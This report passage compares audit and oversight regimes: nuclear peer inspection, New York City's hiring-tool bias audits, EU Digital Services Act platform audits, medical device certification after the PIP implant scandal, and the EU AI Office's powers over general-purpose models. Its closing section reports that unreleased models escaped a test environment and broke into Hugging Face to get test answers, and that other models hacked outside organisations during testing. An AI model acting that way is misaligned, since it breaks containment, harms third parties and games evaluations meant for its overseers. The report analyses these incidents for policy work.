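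Frontier AI has few enough companies for this to be practical. Stelling and colleagues found twelve developers with safety frameworks to score, fewer than INPO's 22 members. But the developers are in several countries, so an American body backed by an American regulator couldn't bind all of them.

It is less clear whether one AI developer's accident would hurt the others. A disaster caused by one developer's model could bring strict regulation on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. But after a smaller failure, customers could switch to a rival, which would then benefit. Unlike reactor owners, AI developers don't owe money when a competitor causes harm. Lawmakers could change that by requiring insurance with a shared pool.

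Competition is a bigger obstacle for AI. Rees noted that regulation limited competition among nuclear operators, and a utility with its own territory lost little by showing a neighbour how it ran a reactor. INPO says that utilities kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete, so sharing may not depend on monopoly once it is a habit. But utilities all sell the same electricity, whereas an engineer from a rival AI company who inspected a developer's training methods might learn what makes its model better. An AI inspection body would therefore find it hard to borrow staff from companies the way INPO borrows them from utilities, even though rivals' engineers are among the few people with the right skills.

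AI technology is also less settled than nuclear power. Most American reactors are versions of two designs that have been running for decades, so an experienced visitor can recognise bad practice quickly. AI developers have no comparable operating experience, and a standard could be out of date before a second round of inspections. INPO has a milder version of this problem with new reactors. Place told Camacho that INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, but that it had helped to bring a next-generation reactor into service in China. A peer inspection body for AI could start with practices that change more slowly than models do, such as protecting secrets, reporting incidents and letting staff raise concerns.

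Nuclear power and AI differ most in the regulator's power to act. Philadelphia Electric could dismiss INPO's criticism for years, but it couldn't restart its reactors without the NRC's approval. American law doesn't require a frontier AI developer to hold an operating licence that an agency could suspend. Unless a regulator has some equivalent power, an industry body could shame or expel a stubborn member, but the member could go on training models.

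## Audits already required of algorithms: hiring tools in New York City and large platforms in the EU

Two laws already make companies pay outsiders to audit algorithms, and they are closer precedents for AI than the rules for reactors, aircraft and company accounts. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audits in late 2024. Neither law targets frontier developers, but auditors under both have to judge systems that the owners understand better than they do, as auditors of frontier AI would.

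### A ratio with no passing mark

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit and the employer has notified candidates of its use, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must repeat the audit every year and post a summary on its website. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who may not have a financial stake in the company.

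The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of another, the first group's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool.

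The city expected that publishing audit results would lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would then buy fairer ones. But a published ratio of 0.6 is also evidence that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination lawsuit under other laws. An employer with a bad result may be safer breaking the audit law than obeying it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

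For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can mislead if the employer interviews only the top tenth. Men and women might be equally likely to score above the median while very few women reach the top tenth.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide this themselves. Two employers could use the same software and reach opposite answers, because the test depends on how much weight their managers say they give it.

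Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how many employers were complying. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The rates were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

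The roughly 95% of employers with no published audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool, or might have posted the report where the students couldn't find it. Some might also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is less informative about warehouses or shops.

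In the reports that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people in the audit business told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If that's common, the public is seeing mainly the favorable results.

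### Audits that obey the law and still say little

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and more bad results than Wright's team had found. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Counting by audit helps reconcile the two findings, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

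A bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most of them. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants haven't given their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If they were all women and the tool selected them, the women's rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, which is higher than the men's.

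On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the other applicants, the figure would fall to 28%.

The law also lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so the resulting ratios provide no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software. A company can therefore post an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data.

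Most of these practices broke no rule. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Often neither the employer nor its auditor can examine how the tool works, because a software vendor owns it and the law puts no duty on the vendor.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcement, July 2023 to June 2025, and judged the system ineffective.

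The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor, puts the number at two. When the Comptroller's staff posed as complainants to test the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

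A better hotline would have a limited effect because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and even more rarely know whether the employer gave it enough weight for the law to apply.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has confirmed these violations, but the department had reached its answer without using its own enforcement workbook or asking the city's technology office for help. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged having limited technical capability in-house and had an arrangement to get such help from the technology office.

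So the department lacked expertise partly because it failed to use experts the city already employed. All 32 companies had also published something, so checking them could not reveal which employers had published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. The department promised to consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly. But it cited limited resources, and declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

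It isn't clear how much the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed. They may be referring to different activities. The department, like anyone else, can read published audits without waiting for a complaint, but it needs legal power to force an employer that hasn't published one to hand over its records.

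The department has grown since. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies in November to expect more aggressive enforcement, backed by more money and staff. The warning concerned the department's work in general, which extends far beyond hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees but does not change the audit rules.

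Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but does not require audits to detect it.

### Europe's yearly audits

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services are covered. Amazon and the clothing retailer Zalando both challenged their inclusion in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

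Article 37 requires each of these services to undergo and pay for an independent audit every year, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes. The platform picks the auditor. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. In the first round, auditors had to check up to 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

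The most ambitious obligations concern "systemic risks". A platform must assess how its service, including its algorithms, might spread illegal content, distort elections or harm children, among other things, and then take steps to reduce those risks. Other obligations are more routine, such as promptly telling people what happened to a post they reported.

Under Article 37, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Either of the last two must come with recommendations and a timetable. The platform publishes the report, with sensitive details removed, and a response saying what it will do.

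The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The results in the table come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), so KPMG is reporting partly on its own work and that of its competitors.

| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
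| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

A service that fails one obligation generally gets a negative overall opinion, even if it meets all the others. Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives a higher count for the first round, 18 of 19, because it includes qualified opinions as well as adverse ones. In 2025 only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive opinion. Services most often failed the duty to tell people promptly about decisions on content they had reported and how to contest them, with 43% of reports negative on this point.

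These auditors did find fault with the clients who paid them, which counts against the simplest worry about letting companies pay for their own audits. But they were harshest on matters like notices and deadlines. In the first round, X was the only service to get any negative opinions on systemic risks. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025. Few people would call it the most harmful service audited, so the number of failed obligations is a poor guide to how much harm a service does.

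### Where the auditors gave no opinion

In the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no opinion on how those platforms handled systemic risks. The European Commission was already investigating the platforms on the same point. In its audit of Facebook alone, EY left out 14 provisions of the law.

The auditors explained that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition of large audit firms, and suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for the practice. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so nothing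 had stopped EY from examining the evidence it had.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, wasn't in the coalition and gave opinions even on obligations the Commission was investigating. It found that X had failed to assess properly how its recommendation algorithm, advertising and content moderation contributed to systemic risks. X claimed to have assessed its data-related risks separately but couldn't show FTI the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a coalition member. BDO gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation.

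The law allowed X to change auditors. Companies do so for ordinary reasons too, and some EU audit rules require it. But X could read the coalition's guidance before hiring BDO, so it could predict where BDO would stay silent. Of the 19 services in the first round, only AliExpress also switched auditors.

The switch probably also made the industry's figures look better. KPMG's percentages for individual obligations add up to 100 without counting missing opinions, so giving no opinion instead of a negative one lowers the negative share. The firms were also inconsistent about when to withhold an opinion. In 2025, X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, though it had rated no single obligation negative. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

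Pornhub's case shows that an auditor can criticize a client and still keep it. In the third round, which platforms were still publishing in December 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that users would move to less safe sites. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI, Pornhub's auditor, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row.

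### Who decides what "timely" means

The DSA contains many words that need interpreting. For example, a platform must handle complaints in a "timely" way and suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its standard and added "Management's definition" where the company had one. Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours and "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which the penalty started with a 24-hour block. Under its contract, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law.

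An auditor who accepts the company's definitions tests whether the company does what it has decided to do. This is close to reviewing whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework, and it has the same weakness. In Holznagel's example, Facebook must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling its users, and campaigners had complained that the setting didn't stay on. EY's report didn't mention this, and Holznagel suspects the firm never asked how easy the law required the choice to be.

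The auditors were just as cautious about algorithms. EY inspected documents and some code for YouTube's recommendation system, but gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar disclaimers for TikTok and LinkedIn. They withheld judgement even though the law requires auditors to have technical expertise and gives them access to the relevant data, both of which AI auditors often lack.

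In the auditors' defence, nobody had audited duties like these before, and the Commission's detailed rules require platforms to share their benchmarks with auditors. An auditor who invented a stricter standard might turn out to be wrong. Holznagel replies that a company's benchmark can be a useful measurement without settling what the law means, and that some disagreement among auditors would help the public work out what it should mean. FTI was more specific in places. For example, it ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions to judge whether they were written in plain language.

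The regulator could also supply the missing standard. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them. The guidelines give auditors a firmer standard than the company's own definition, though FTI was willing to fail a client before they existed.

### The Commission did its own investigating

Albert writes that the Commission's enforcement decisions rest on its own legal findings, and that audits can at most provide background. The timing of the first fine supports this. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, almost a year before any platform published an audit, and fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The part of the case about systemic risk, where FTI had found the most serious failings, was still open.

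KPMG also traces the Commission's other cases to the Commission's own questions. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding promises from the company and one with the fine on X. The Commission may well have used the audits as leads without announcing it. But the clearest influence was the Commission's on the audits, because its investigations determined what auditors left out.

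Enforcement has since increased. The Commission has fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. AliExpress was one of the four platforms whose first auditors gave no opinion on systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law.

### Two laws compared

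| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | In practice, the employer decides | The Commission decides |
| Standard | A fixed calculation with no passing mark | Legal duties, often read through the platform's own definitions |
| Auditor | The employer chooses and pays | The platform chooses and pays |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, with no central archive | A redacted report and the platform's response |
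| Largest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Enforcement so far | Mostly waiting for complaints | The Commission's own investigations |

Auditors in Gujarat had both a repeatable measurement and a legal limit to compare it with, but neither the New York law nor the EU law provides both. Auditors in New York calculate an impact ratio, which anyone with the applicants' data can recalculate, but the law sets no limit for it. Platforms can breach their duties under the EU law, but there is no agreed way to measure a breach where the duties concern systemic risks. Neither law created a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, though the Comptroller's review of 32 audits in New York suggests that such a body would find many faults.

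The difference in results is due more to the regulatory backstop than to the audits. The Commission can demand information and impose fines large enough to matter to a global company, so it could act on X even though X had found a less critical auditor. New York's department had weaker powers and didn't fully use them. Better bias audits would have made little difference there unless the department read them carefully. The EU's problem is closer to waste, because platforms pay for hundreds of pages of audits each year and the Commission still has to find out the most important things itself.

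The Commission has so far tolerated silence on matters under investigation, but it could use its evaluation of the DSA to rule this out. On December 4, 2026, it asked the public for evidence on how well the law is working, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, Peers notes, so OpenAI will soon have to hire an auditor for it under the DSA, separately from its duties under the EU's AI Act. EY would not vouch for the design of YouTube's video recommendation algorithm, and ChatGPT's auditor will have to decide whether to say anything about the model that writes its answers.

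## The European Union: private product certifiers and the AI Office

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI in two ways. It treats AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, much as EU law treats lifts and pacemakers. The system must be assessed before it goes on sale, in some cases by a private certifier. The large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT don't need a certifier. Their developers can follow a voluntary code, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them directly.

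The certifiers are the older half of this arrangement, and their record in medical devices includes one of Europe's worst product scandals.

### How a private firm lets a product onto the market

Many products need a CE mark before anyone can sell them in the EU. The manufacturer usually checks its own product and applies the mark itself. For riskier products, a notified body, which is a private certifier authorised by a member state, must approve the product or the way the manufacturer makes it. No public agency approves most medical devices in Europe, so the notified body's decision is the main check before an implant such as a pacemaker is sold.

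The manufacturer pays the notified body and can choose one from any member state, and the certificate is valid in all of them. A lax certifier in one country can therefore let products onto the whole European market, and the other countries depend on that country's government to notice.

### Eight announced visits to a breast implant factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. From 1997 its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV had to review PIP's design documents and its quality system, the procedures for making every implant to the approved design. It then had to visit from time to time to check that PIP was following those procedures.

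The documents described a medical-grade gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it along with everyone else.

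PIP did deceive TÜV, but as with Boeing's revision numbers, a fairly simple request for records could have exposed the problem. A company that makes thousands of implants has to buy enough gel to fill them, so an auditor could have compared purchases of the approved gel with the number of implants leaving the factory.

The courts had to decide whether TÜV should have asked. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. The EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, and had to do so only when it had evidence that a device might not comply. But such evidence would usually come from those same visits, tests and records. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

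The EU court left it to each country to decide when a patient can sue a certifier, and the French courts disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court set that decision aside in 2018. In 2021, more than a decade after the implants came off the market, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. Liability can make a certifier more careful, but TÜV could hardly have known during its visits how the courts would rule.

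### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

The EU replaced its medical device rules in 2017. Several of the changes match what went wrong at PIP closely.

| Weakness at PIP | The 2017 regulation |
|---|---|
| TÜV announced every visit | The certifier must make at least one unannounced visit every five years |
| Nobody tested an implant | The certifier must test samples in connection with unannounced visits |
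| Nobody compared purchases with output | For the riskiest devices, the certifier checks, where appropriate, that quantities of materials match the number of finished devices |
| Each country vetted its own certifiers | Experts from the Commission and other member states join the assessment |
| The manufacturer chose and paid the certifier | No change |

Every existing certifier had to apply again under these rules, and the vetting was slow. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, governments had designated 20 certifiers, compared with more than 50 under the old law. Manufacturers, meanwhile, needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years.

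By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's proposal to extend the deadline. Many manufacturers also contributed to the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, and in March 2023 the EU moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the regulation itself, for instance by ending the five-year limit on certificates.

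The EU improved its oversight of medical device certifiers, but too few certifiers met the new standard, so it had to let devices with old certificates stay on sale for years. A government can't easily enforce a certificate requirement when products lack certificates because they are waiting for certifiers to review them. AI has fewer qualified assessors than medical devices had, so an AI audit law with a fixed start date could run into the same problem.

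### Which AI systems need an outside certifier

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products that other EU laws already cover, such as software that reads scans in a medical device. The rest have uses that the act lists, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and running power or water supplies. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must manage its risks, document how it works, check the quality of its data and allow for human oversight.

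For most of the listed uses, the provider alone decides whether it has done all this.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Part of a product that already needs a certifier, such as many medical devices | The product's notified body |
| Biometric system, such as face recognition, that fully follows official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
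| Biometric system where those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully followed them | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exams | The provider |

When the police or immigration authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

New York City's law is stricter in one respect, because it requires an outside audit of hiring software, which the EU lets the software's maker assess in-house. But the EU rules cover far more than a ratio of selection rates, and they bind the vendor. A provider can also conclude that its system falls outside the high-risk rules because the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must write down its reasons, and it can't use this exception if the system profiles people, so the high-risk rules should still cover a lot of hiring software.

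When an AI system does need a notified body, that body gets more access than TÜV used at PIP. It reviews the provider's quality system and technical documents, can examine the data used to train and test the system, and can run its own tests if the provider's were inadequate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body.

These assessments depend on standards that are late. The act's requirements are broad (data must be "sufficiently representative", for example), and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical detail. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that date. They put no draft out for public consultation until October 2025, when they released one on quality systems.

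Late standards also increase the need for certifiers, since a maker of face recognition software may assess itself only if it has standards to follow. Governments first have to appoint the national authorities that will designate those certifiers. In its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission was still reminding member states to appoint these authorities and fund them properly.

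Before the rules began to apply, an EU package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed their start for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the original proposal tied the delay to whether the standards and the certification system were ready. The August 2028 date falls just before the last extended deadline for medical devices, so some of the certifiers now working through the backlog of devices will have to start checking the AI inside them at about the same time.

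### A voluntary code for the largest models

General-purpose models came under a different system in August 2025. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need anyone to certify the model.

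The AI Act says little about how companies should meet its requirements for general-purpose AI models, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, each company writes its own safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, along with a report on each covered model. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. The AI Office doesn't have to approve a framework before a model goes on sale, but it can challenge a company whose framework is too weak, a power that California's SB 53 doesn't clearly give regulators.

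According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were on the list. Companies that have not signed the code must still obey the act, but have to show their compliance in another way.

According to a Future of Life Institute (2025) summary of the code, qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company should let the evaluators see the model's reasoning and internal calculations, and let them test the version with the fewest safeguards.

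The second exception is realistic because few people can do this work, but it also weakens outside evaluation most when evaluators are scarce. A company that offers little time, low pay or poor access will find it harder to recruit evaluators, and someone then has to judge whether its efforts were reasonable.

Access is uncertain even when a company finds evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They write that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The company also chooses the evaluators, as a platform chooses its auditor under the Digital Services Act.

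The Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to its invitation to sign, it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Christoph adds that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

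These rewards make sense if signing predicts good behaviour, but it may not. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other chemical companies. The AI Office can avoid that mistake by checking what signatories do, but it needs staff to do this.

### Seventy-two people and a panel of sixty

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The rest had other jobs, such as promoting the use of AI.

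Those 72 people outnumber the 45 who oversaw Boeing for the FAA, though the FAA's office dealt with only one manufacturer. The PCAOB has more than 800 people. But only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so a small team could know each of them well if it concentrated on them. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI recommended this focus to Soares, and said only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

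The office's expertise is stronger than its size suggests. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Transformer found that, despite its low pay, the office had attracted some top researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND. In July 2026 the office appointed another Oxford researcher, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser.

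The AI Office may gain 38 more staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as already joining the office, but Soares reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Meanwhile, the office's duties have grown to include supervising AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

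Outside experts fill part of the gap. A Commission page on its Scientific Panel lists 60 independent members, who serve two-year terms and mostly work in universities. Miles Brundage, who wants private auditors for frontier AI, is one of them. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the office to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. The panel can therefore push the Commission to look into a problem, but can't make it act on what it finds.

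### From conversation to recall

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its powers look a lot like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

1. **Talk.** The AI Office holds "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice".
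2. **Demand information.** A developer that ignores a formal request or gives misleading answers can face a fine.
3. **Evaluate the model.** The office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, generally when documents haven't settled the matter or the Scientific Panel has raised an alert.
4. **Require changes.** The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or accept the developer's own promises and make them binding.
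5. **Fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
6. **Restrict or recall.** The Commission can order a developer to limit a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

For any company with annual sales above roughly 2.2 billion, the maximum fine exceeds the 67 million needed in the earlier honest-audit example. Christoph calculates that the EU maximum for a company like Alphabet would be more than €9 billion.

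The European Commission's power to evaluate models goes further than the powers auditors have under the laws in New York or the Digital Services Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logging, so the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run. A company that knew the tests could prepare for them, as KPMG did with the PCAOB's inspection lists. The American and British testing institutes, by contrast, rely largely on developers' agreement.

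The Commission also chooses the experts, which removes the usual conflict of interest. The developer can object to an expert but can't pick a replacement. When the Commission judges experts' independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule on contracts could exclude some of the most qualified people, because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models got it by working with the developers. But the Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it can still appoint these people if there is no one else.

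Lawyers disagree about how much the sanctions at the top of the pyramid are worth. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't restrict models in the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The Commission says it can restrict models, and the implementing regulation even lets it keep one off the market as an urgent interim measure before opening formal proceedings. It is harder to answer Scannell's other point, that a ban in the EU might achieve little if people could still get the model over the internet.

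Political pressure may also make the Commission hesitate. When it announced in July 2026 that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. The developers that the AI Office supervises most closely are mostly American.

### When a model escapes before its release

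The first real test of these powers comes from two incidents just before the powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the aim was to obtain the test answers. On 31 July Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing.

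The Commission moved up the pyramid one level at a time. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, MLex reported. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

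On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Touzet had said in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". A case opened in December or January would fall within that period, but a fine could take much longer. The Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act.

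The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act didn't apply. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that aren't yet on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the drafters apparently didn't consider a test that begins in a closed environment and ends on somebody else's servers.

The Commission told MLex that using a model inside the company might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He argued that the EU needs to change the law if the exemption is that broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks the current text is enough, because nobody should read it as creating a "regulatory black hole" once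 an experimental model leaves its controlled environment.

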